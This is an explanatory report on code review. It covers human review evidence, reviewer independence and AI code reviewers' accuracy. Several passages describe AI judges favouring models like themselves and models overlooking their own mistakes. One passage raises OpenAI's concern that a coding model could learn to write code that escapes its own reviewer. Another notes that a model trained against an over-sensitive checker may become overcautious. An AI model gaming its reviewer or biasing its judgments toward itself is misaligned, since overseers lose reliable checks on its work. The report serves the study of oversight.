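Reviewers' familiarity with the code does seem to matter. In the Microsoft survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the change was the main difficulty in review. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists understanding the reason for a change as a continuing problem, along with slow responses, repeated reviews of the same change, and large changes.

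Reviewers are therefore most useful for faults they can recognise in the code they are shown, such as a wrong condition, a forgotten case, confusing code or a textbook security flaw. They are less reliable when a fault depends on something they are not shown, such as missing code. About half the errors that inspection found at Aetna were logic errors, and most of those were omissions. Fagan's teams looked for omissions by following every branch of the program, but a modern reviewer may read only the changed lines.

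Mismatches between separate parts of a system are also hard to see. The CrowdStrike crash came from a mismatch between a configuration format and the program that read it. A reviewer who read only one of the two would have had no reason to object.

### Size and reading speed

Fagan recommended inspecting systems code at about 150 lines an hour, after each person had prepared at about 125 lines an hour. He also advised limiting sessions to two hours and holding at most two a day, because teams found fewer errors as they tired.

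At that speed, Google's median change of 24 lines would take about 10 minutes to read. A change of 1,250 lines would take more than eight hours, spread over three days. Changes of about that size at Google received an average of 12.5 comments, or one for every 100 lines. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers made fewer useful comments as changes grew larger. Google strongly encourages small changes.

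If an engineer divides a large change into ten parts, each part is easier to read, but a fault in how the parts work together may not appear in any of them. At least one reviewer should look at the complete design.

The evidence does not support one speed limit for all code. At Aetna, teams inspected 539 statements an hour and still achieved the 82% detection rate, but their business software was easier to read than an operating system. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the sensitive data in the error message. Time made no significant difference to finding the outdated password protection, because extra time doesn't help reviewers who lack the knowledge to recognize a problem.

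Time also limits how much code people can review. The median developer at Google spent 2.6 hours a week on review, which is enough for about 390 lines at Fagan's speed for systems code.

### Does more review lead to fewer faults?

McIntosh and colleagues looked for a link between review and later defects in four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They divided each release into components and measured each one's review coverage, the share of its changes that someone had reviewed. They also counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. Their statistical models accounted for other likely causes of defects, including a component's size, its earlier defects, and the number of people who had made only occasional changes to it.

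Higher review coverage was associated with significantly fewer defects in two of the four releases. The researchers then looked only at components with full coverage, which left enough data to analyze three releases. In all three, components had more defects when a larger share of their changes had passed review without discussion. Hasty review, defined as approval at more than 200 lines an hour, was significantly associated with defects in only one. This measure was rough because it used the time from upload to approval, so a reviewer who waited a day and then skimmed the code would have appeared careful.

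The largest estimate was for Qt 5.0, where components in which authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes were expected to have five additional defects. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015) extended this work in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* and also found a link between defects and reviewers' expertise.

The result for coverage depends on the method of comparison. The next table shows the share of components with at least one later defect, calculated from the counts in the 2014 study.

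| Release | Every change reviewed | Some changes not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |

In this simple comparison, full review coverage was associated with significantly fewer defects only in Qt 5.1. After the researchers controlled for other causes, coverage was significantly associated with defects in Qt 5.0 but not in Qt 5.1.

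Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis on the Qt data, applied it to Google's Chrome browser, and found the same instability. The effect of review changed from release to release and depended on which other measures they included. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. In a further analysis, they found only indirect links between review and defects. For example, changes without discussion were more common in files that had already had many defects, and those files went on to have more.

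Poor review and later defects can be correlated without one causing the other. For example, nine Qt components for communicating through serial ports had many defects, and people had reviewed no more than 10% of the changes to them. But developers had started this code before Qt adopted the code review tool Gerrit, in an experimental area with looser rules. The code may have been faulty because it was immature, and review might not have prevented most of the defects.

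The bias can also make review look useless or even harmful. If a team reviews its riskiest code most carefully, that code may still have more defects than simple code that nobody checked. The lack of a stable correlation is therefore not evidence that review fails.

The experiments with planted flaws show that reviewers find some faults before release, and that telling them what to look for helps. It is still uncertain how many failures review prevents in a real product, partly because tests might have caught some of the same faults. A fair test would randomly assign similar changes to review or no review and count the faults that reached users, but neither these experiments nor the coverage studies did this.

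### Protection against a dishonest insider or a stolen account

Besides helping to catch mistakes, the second-approver rule makes it harder for one dishonest employee, or a thief with one employee's password, to tamper with a product. The attacker must also persuade, deceive or impersonate a second person. The record of who approved the change helps investigators afterwards.

SLSA Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to a change, which is stricter than requiring one approval from someone other than the author. Suppose a project accepts proposals from the public, and a thief steals one trusted reviewer's account. Under the weaker rule, the thief could propose a change from a new public account and approve it with the stolen one. Level 4 would block this attack because an outsider's proposal needs approval from two trusted reviewers.

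The rule offers little protection if the second person approves without reading carefully, or if a harmful change is disguised as an ordinary mistake. The flaws in the two experiments were not disguised, yet without a prompt most reviewers missed three of the four. If a reviewer has a 21% chance of noticing each harmful change, an insider has a 79% chance of getting one past review and, if the reviews are independent, about a 31% chance of getting five past (0.79⁵). Those odds might deter an insider who fears dismissal, but a thief using someone else's account has less to lose.

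Two dishonest colleagues can approve each other's changes, and one person who controls two trusted accounts can approve their own. An attacker with an administrator's powers may be able to suspend the review rule. SLSA's requirement for a continuous record makes this easier to discover but does not prevent it.

An attacker can bypass code review by tampering with an outside package that the product uses, or with the finished program after review. Review also works poorly for files that people can't read. SLSA requires review software to show a readable comparison of text files, but only recommends an understandable display for other kinds. Two approvers can confirm where a file of model weights came from, for example, but can't check its contents by reading it.

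Customers who rely on a supplier's claim of two-person review should ask which other controls are in place. SLSA (2025) discussed letting suppliers make this claim before they meet all the requirements of Level 3. This would credit a useful practice, but the claim would be weaker without continuous enforcement, because two people might have reviewed most changes but not those that went in through an exception.

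## When are two reviewers independent?

A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one missed and being free to report it. Independence therefore has two meanings. Organisational independence means that nobody with an interest in the release controls what the reviewer examines or reports. Statistical independence means that one reviewer missing a fault doesn't change the chance that the other misses it. Either can exist without the other. Two rival firms may overlook the same fault, and two colleagues may notice different faults but report neither because their manager wants the release to go ahead.

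### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The engineering standard IEEE 1012 covers verification, which checks that software meets its requirements, and validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. An annex to IEEE (2005) defines independent verification and validation, and IEEE (2025) is the current edition. Engineers usually divide this independence into three parts.

| Independence | What it requires | What it guards against |
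|---|---|---|
| Technical | The reviewers did not help build the system, and form their own understanding of it | Inheriting the developers' assumptions |
| Managerial | The reviewers have a separate chain of command, and choose what to examine, how and when | Pressure to skip a check or soften a finding |
| Financial | The developers do not control the reviewers' budget | The threat of losing money for reporting bad news |

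A colleague who reviews a pull request may have some technical independence, but usually has the same manager and budget as the author.

NASA requires all three for its most important software. The requirement, *SWE-141* in its software engineering handbook, applies to human spaceflight, projects costing more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and projects with significant radioactive material. It also covers some cheaper missions whose loss NASA would find hard to accept, and senior officials can add others. A dedicated NASA facility does the work unless the agency approves another provider. The reviewers can't belong to a company associated with the developer.

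The reviewers start no later than the review of the system's requirements, before most of the code exists, because code that correctly implements a wrong requirement can still fail. They then check the design and code, concentrating on the parts where failure would do the most harm. NASA attributes failures such as the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 largely to software problems and a lack of comprehensive independent validation.

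Funding is a weak point in the programme. If NASA can't fund the review of a qualifying project, the project must pay for it or obtain a waiver. If the project pays, the reviewers' financial independence is at risk unless someone else controls the budget. A waiver can remove the review altogether. Outside auditors of AI companies face a similar problem when the companies they audit pay them.

### Therac-25: a manufacturer that checked itself

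The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published a detailed investigation in 1993.

Earlier AECL machines had hardware interlocks, physical safety devices that prevented a dangerous beam even if the software failed. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. One programmer had written the software, reusing some code from an earlier model. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis because it assumed testing had dealt with them.

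In March 1986, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. The software registered only part of the change, and the machine gave the patient a massive overdose. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into use, and it overdosed a second patient three weeks later. The hospital's physicist and the operator then found that they could reproduce the fault by entering the correction quickly.

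The physicist had no part in building the machine and did not work for AECL, which sold it and was the main judge of its safety after each accident. Before release, outside reviewers would have had less reason to accept a safety analysis that ignored the software, and they could have insisted on keeping the interlocks. They might still have missed a fault that depended on typing speed.

### How much a second reviewer adds

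Organisational independence allows reviewers to report what they find, but they can still overlook the same faults. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is:

both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same faults. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the reviewers both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12% of faults, which is three times the 4% they would both miss if their misses were independent.

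| Correlation | Faults both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A team that knows only the 20% miss rate can't tell which row applies to it. To find out, the team can plant known faults in some code, have both reviewers read the code separately, and count the faults that neither finds.

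### Why separate reviewers miss the same faults

Reviewers' misses can correlate even if the reviewers never communicate, because some faults are harder to find than others. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically that this kind of variation in difficulty is enough to make separately written programs fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. The same reasoning applies to reviewers.

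Suppose that a reviewer has a 5% chance of missing each fault in the easier half and a 35% chance of missing each fault in the harder half. The average miss rate is 20%. Two such reviewers, working separately, both miss 0.05² = 0.25% of the easier faults and 0.35² = 12.25% of the harder ones. The average is 6.25%, compared with 4% if all faults were equally difficult. The extra 2.25 percentage points are the variance of the miss rate across faults (0.15²), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14 in the earlier formula.

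Of the faults that both reviewers miss, 98% are from the harder half. A third reviewer of the same kind would reduce the share of faults that everyone misses to 2.15%, compared with 0.8% if the reviewers were independent.

The remedy is to choose reviewers who find different things difficult. If one misses 5% of the first half and 35% of the second, and the other does the reverse, together they miss only 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75% of each half, compared with 4% overall if their misses were independent. A security specialist and an engineer who knows the product might come closer to this opposite pattern than two security specialists would.

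Difficulty can come from the instructions as well as the code. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) explains that people with similar training or reference books tend to misread the same unclear passages in a specification. Two reviewers who rely on the same wrong description of a change may both approve it.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of independence used programs instead of reviewers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Each version checks the others, so the method's reliability depends on how often they fail together.

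In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million more. In each case, the researchers compared the program's 241 outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

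The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. The difference was 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 degrees, not only when it is 180. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a shared teacher can't explain the overlap.

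Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said the experiment's student programmers had used a casual process, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to their own six-version study, in which only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 removed before acceptance.

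Knight and Leveson replied that the six-version study had counted identical faults, not tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote goes wrong whenever most of the versions fail. They also said that the 200 tests only screened programs the students had already tested, and that these programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. A NASA team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

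The NASA result is the most convincing part of the reply because it is evidence against the claim that a more disciplined process would remove the correlation. The objection about size is harder to dismiss because Knight and Leveson's programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and the two researchers acknowledged that their result might not extend to other problems.

They also did not conclude that redundancy was useless. Their programs failed in 0.07% of cases on average, while groups of three that voted failed in 0.004%. Voting helped a great deal, though less than independence would predict. That shortfall matters most when the required failure rate is tiny. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs.

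### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

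Most of the shared failures came from two of the 15 launch conditions. Many programs had to find the smallest circle enclosing three points but used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages, so changing the company or the language did not ensure that the programs failed differently.

Voting helped here too, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But a single very poor program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and a vote easily overrules one bad program. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

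### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Models from different companies may learn from similar data, so they won't necessarily make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, such pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a harder set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

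Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same basic design. It was also higher for more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. These percentages can't be used as ρ in the formula above, because they describe only questions that both models got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to ρ. It starts from the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). The basic measure is:

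similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models in fact agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. When both models have the same error rate, this measure equals ρ. Goel and colleagues refined it to include how much probability the models give each wrong answer. They too found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

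They then asked nine models to judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

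Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to a judge model marking another model's wrong answer correct because it would have given the same answer itself. Both studies relied mainly on exam-style questions and on models that companies have since replaced, so they don't show how often two current models would miss the same fault in code.

### Models that review their own work

Many studies find that models favour their own output, but a model might rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews attempts to separate bias from real differences in quality, including tests on tasks with checkable answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so removing the author's name from a pull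 request would probably not make a model an impartial reviewer of its own code.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the practical effect with 37 models and nine sets of problems. One model solved each problem and another accepted or rejected the answer. They defined the benefit of review as the share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the share of all answers that were correct. If a model is right 60% of the time, and 75% of the answers its reviewer accepts are right, the benefit is 15 percentage points.

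Reviewers from a different model family helped most, and models that reviewed their own answers helped least. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that some models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model finds little more.

### Mixed pairs of reviewers

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested pairs of reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. One review by Claude, in a new session without the original conversation, found 56 of the errors, and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviews missed the same 65 errors, or 43%, compared with the 36% expected if their misses were independent. This implies a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses.

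Together the two models found 85 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Results also varied between runs. Claude's other two reviews found only 37 and 29 errors.

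A new session did little to change which errors Claude found. Two Claude reviews in new sessions shared 52% of their findings, and a new-session review shared 60% with one in the original conversation. The overlap with other companies' models averaged 41%.

A different model can also add false alarms. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) combined the findings of pairs of models reviewing code and got a lower overall score than the best single model, because the second model raised more false alarms than it found new bugs. In 19 of 150 code samples, none of the five models tested found anything. Song's comparison of pairs counted only the errors found, so a mixed pair could score better even if it raised more false alarms.

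### When the related reviewer is the better choice

A strong reviewer that resembles the author can catch more than a weak one that doesn't. Suppose an author's own checks miss 20% of faults, and a team can choose between two reviewers. One is a strong model from the author's family that misses 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.4 between its misses and the author's. The other is an unrelated but weaker model that misses 40%, with no correlation. For two different miss rates, p and q, the formula becomes:

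both miss = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With the related reviewer, 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 6.8% of faults escape, compared with 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% with the unrelated one. The related reviewer is better as long as the correlation is below 0.5.

A weak reviewer can also make the code worse if it is allowed to change it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final version, either the original or a corrected one.

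| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three wrong ones but broke 13 correct ones. Claude fixed three and broke three when it reviewed its own. GPT-5.5's solutions benefited most from review by Claude, which was both a different model and the stronger reviewer.

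Xiang and colleagues note that the drop might have been smaller if the reviewer had first decided whether to change anything. In ordinary code review, a mistaken objection from GPT-5.5 would have taken up Claude's time, but Claude could have kept its correct solution.

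## How well do AI systems review code?

AI reviewers can find most of the known bugs in many open-source changes, but they approve many changes that are subtly wrong. In recent studies, the share of problems they found ranged from about 1% to 80%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the AI systems reviewed and what the researchers counted.

### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer is usually a language model that a harness runs when someone opens a pull request. The harness gives the model the author's description and the diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes. It may also supply the project's coding rules and the bug report that prompted the change.

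Most early AI reviewers saw little more than the diff. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built into its coding agent Codex. The paper says that a reviewer with only the diff is fastest but often misses how the change affects the rest of the code.

In the change that makes a coding assistant read large files in pieces, the diff might show a correct function that returns one piece at a time, while an older function in another file still expects the whole text. A reviewer with access to the whole code base can search for every function that uses the new one. If it can also run code, it can create a large file, read it in pieces, and check that the rejoined text matches the original. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 both kinds of access, the model found more serious problems and made fewer wrong comments.

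AI reviewers read code much more than they test it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that reading and searching took up 75% of the reviewers' steps and running code only 8%. The reviewers opened the file with the known bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so their main weakness was working out what was wrong with the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both said that it worked as intended.

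A review may end in comments or in a verdict. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents look for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings to remove mistakes, and rank the rest by severity. This takes about 20 minutes on average. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation says the findings neither approve nor block a change. Other teams have the AI reviewer return "pass" or "fail", and a "fail" stops the change.

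### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of faults that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of its comments that are correct. Suppose some code contains 10 faults and a reviewer makes 8 comments, 6 of which each identify a different fault. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. If the reviewer reported every suspicion, it might find 9 of the faults but make 30 comments. Recall would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 30%.

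This trade-off already appeared in CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to criticise ChatGPT's programming answers (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). CriticGPT received only a question and an answer, with no code base. For most of its training examples, contractors planted subtle bugs in the answers and described them.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases for answers with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught more planted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per answer. Longer critiques tended to cover more real bugs but were also more likely to include invented ones. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

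### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

By late 2025, OpenAI was using the Codex reviewer on every pull request inside the company. Trębacz and colleagues explain when a comment is worth making with a cost-benefit formula:

value of a comment = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong. C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the damage from a wrong comment.

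Suppose that catching a fault saves 60 minutes of work, checking a comment takes 10, and a wrong comment wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At 30%, the average is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6, so the comment loses time and the reviewer should not make it. The break-even probability is 37.5%. If catching the fault would save 600 minutes instead, the break-even probability drops to about 5%. By this formula, a reviewer should report even unlikely faults if missing them would waste a great deal of time.

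OpenAI chose to give up some recall for higher precision because developers tend to bypass a slow or noisy reviewer. This is a reasonable default for everyday work, but a reviewer of code that controls payments or permissions should report more possible problems. Teams can adjust the balance with written instructions for a project or part of it.

OpenAI also uses automated checkers to grade code while training the models that write it. These checkers favour recall, because a missed fault could reward the model for bad code, whereas an occasional wrong objection takes up no developer's time. They can also use extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer has to infer the author's intention from incomplete descriptions, and a person has to check its comments. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both jobs, because a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive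 checker may become too cautious to be a useful reviewer.

The Codex reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These figures are only a rough guide to precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless edit to satisfy a wrong one. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz (2025) described cases where a comment seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed it was right.

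The figures also don't measure recall. A fault that the reviewer misses produces no comment, so it can't lower the 46%. OpenAI regards the similar rates as a sign that Codex is not learning to write code that escapes its own reviewer, which is the same underlying model. This is weak evidence, because a model often misses its own mistakes.

One of OpenAI's own tests gives some reason for concern. As the reviewer's thinking budget shrank, the share of problems it found fell faster on code written by Codex than on human-written code. The test included only problems that people had already identified. Trębacz also said that some developers had begun to rely on a favourable review as proof that code was safe to deploy.

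### Tests on known bugs

Researchers can measure an AI reviewer's recall, the share of bugs it finds, by giving it old changes that introduced bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reviewers on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each with one known bug. The best reviewer found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful.

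Yang, He and colleagues got much higher results with newer models and access to the whole code base. Their test, CRBugBench, has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half, people found it afterwards. Counting only its five highest-ranked comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the bugs in the first half and 64.2% in the second, an average of 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, averaged 47.7%.

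The reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the diff alone. On 800 further tasks from two private code bases at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects.

The researchers also calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure depends on how they built the test. Human reviewers had, by definition, caught every bug in the first half and none in the second, so the combined rate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2%. The test can't include bugs that nobody ever noticed. The researchers also didn't measure precision. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and they scored only whether one matched the known bug.

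### Wrong patches that pass the tests

A harder case is code that looks right and passes its tests but is wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 such cases and correct ones mixed together. All were patches (proposed fixes) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites.

Every patch had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark for coding agents. The researchers labelled each patch correct or wrong mainly by whether it also passed SWE-ABS, a stricter set of tests. They later rechecked all the labels and changed 11, which left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

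Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, 810 reviews in total. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had the bug report and the whole code base, and could run commands and write their own tests. They had no internet access and could not see the stricter tests or the official fix. They had to pass or fail each patch, and could fail it only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

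| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
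| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

The models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches in every setting. All three caught more of them at high effort than at low effort, though the difference for Sonnet was not statistically clear. Opus made almost all of its improvement by medium effort, while Sonnet and Haiku still improved a lot between medium and high. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without any recorded thinking, and 6 of those were wrong.

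The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan for Opus before the main reviews. They chose the hypotheses for Sonnet and Haiku after collecting the data, so those results are exploratory.

The acceptance rates can be used to estimate how many faults would get past the reviewer. By the researchers' count, the stricter tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original ones. Out of 1,000 such patches, 167 would be wrong and 833 correct. Opus at medium effort accepts 26/55 of the wrong ones, or 79, and 33/35 of the correct ones, or 785:

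share of accepted patches still wrong = 79 / (79 + 785) = 9.1%

The review would therefore reduce the share of wrong patches from 16.7% to 9.1%. It would also reject 48 correct patches along with 88 wrong ones, so about a third of its rejections would be mistakes. The false-alarm rate behind this estimate comes from only two rejections among 35 correct patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

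A more serious doubt about the labels is that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. A reviewer that accepted such a patch may have been right. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model described the tested defect in its feedback. It may have accepted the patch because it considered the defect outside the request.

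Without those 32 patches, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the remaining 23, or 35%, and the benefit of higher effort was no longer statistically clear for any model. The doubt about the 32 is uncertain because it comes from a single coder, Opus 5.5, which was also one of the models tested. Similarly, in 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches, the reviewer pointed to a real defect that the official fix also has.

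The models may also have seen some of the official fixes in training. Given only the bug reports, Opus reproduced 67% of the changed lines in those fixes, not counting lines already in the reports. Remembering a fix did not seem to help it review patches. At medium effort, Opus accepted 64% of wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix and 27% when it could recall only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may have compared a patch with the fix it remembered instead of checking the code. Results on new, private code could differ.

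Zax Shen, the first author, develops Trust My Bot, a harness that uses AI review as a gate, and Hanling Zhang is part of the same project. They concluded that no setting is a strong gate, which does little to promote such a product. They have published most of their data so that others can check it.

### How developers respond to AI comments

How often developers adopt AI reviewers' suggestions is one sign of how useful they find them in everyday work. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects from 2022 to November 2025. AI reviewers started 56% of the conversations. Developers adopted 16.6% of the specific code edits that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested.

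The AI reviewers suggested 88,011 edits and people suggested 25,673. Developers adopted about 14,500 edits from each group, leaving about 73,000 AI edits that they did not adopt. Even if the AI edits were useful overall, developers had to sort through far more of them than human ones.

Developers reject some AI suggestions for reasons other than errors, so a low adoption rate does not mean that all the rejected suggestions were wrong. In a sample of 383 rejected suggestions that had received a reply, 28.7% contained incorrect code. In another 24.0% of cases, the developer fixed the problem differently, so the comment may have been useful. Other suggestions were unnecessary or did not match the developer's preferences.

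People and AI reviewers also used comments differently. More than 95% of AI comments proposed improvements or reported defects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments asked about things like the purpose of a change. More than 85% of the conversations started by AI reviewers ended after the first comment.

The comparison has limits. Human reviewers suggested a specific edit in only 21% of their conversations, compared with 57% for AI reviewers, and may have done so mainly when the right edit was obvious. Some comments from human accounts may have come from AI tools, and the data predate the current models.

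Results also vary between products. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers accepted 36.4% of comments from CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, and rejected 56.3%. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. The gap between these figures overstates the difference, because engineers can ignore a finding without marking it as incorrect.

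### Instructions for AI agents

AI reviewers did much worse on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a particular project. Such a file might list the commands for running tests or forbid changes to certain folders. A bad edit can alter everything the agent does in that project, but ordinary software tests can't show whether the file's rules are accurate or necessary.

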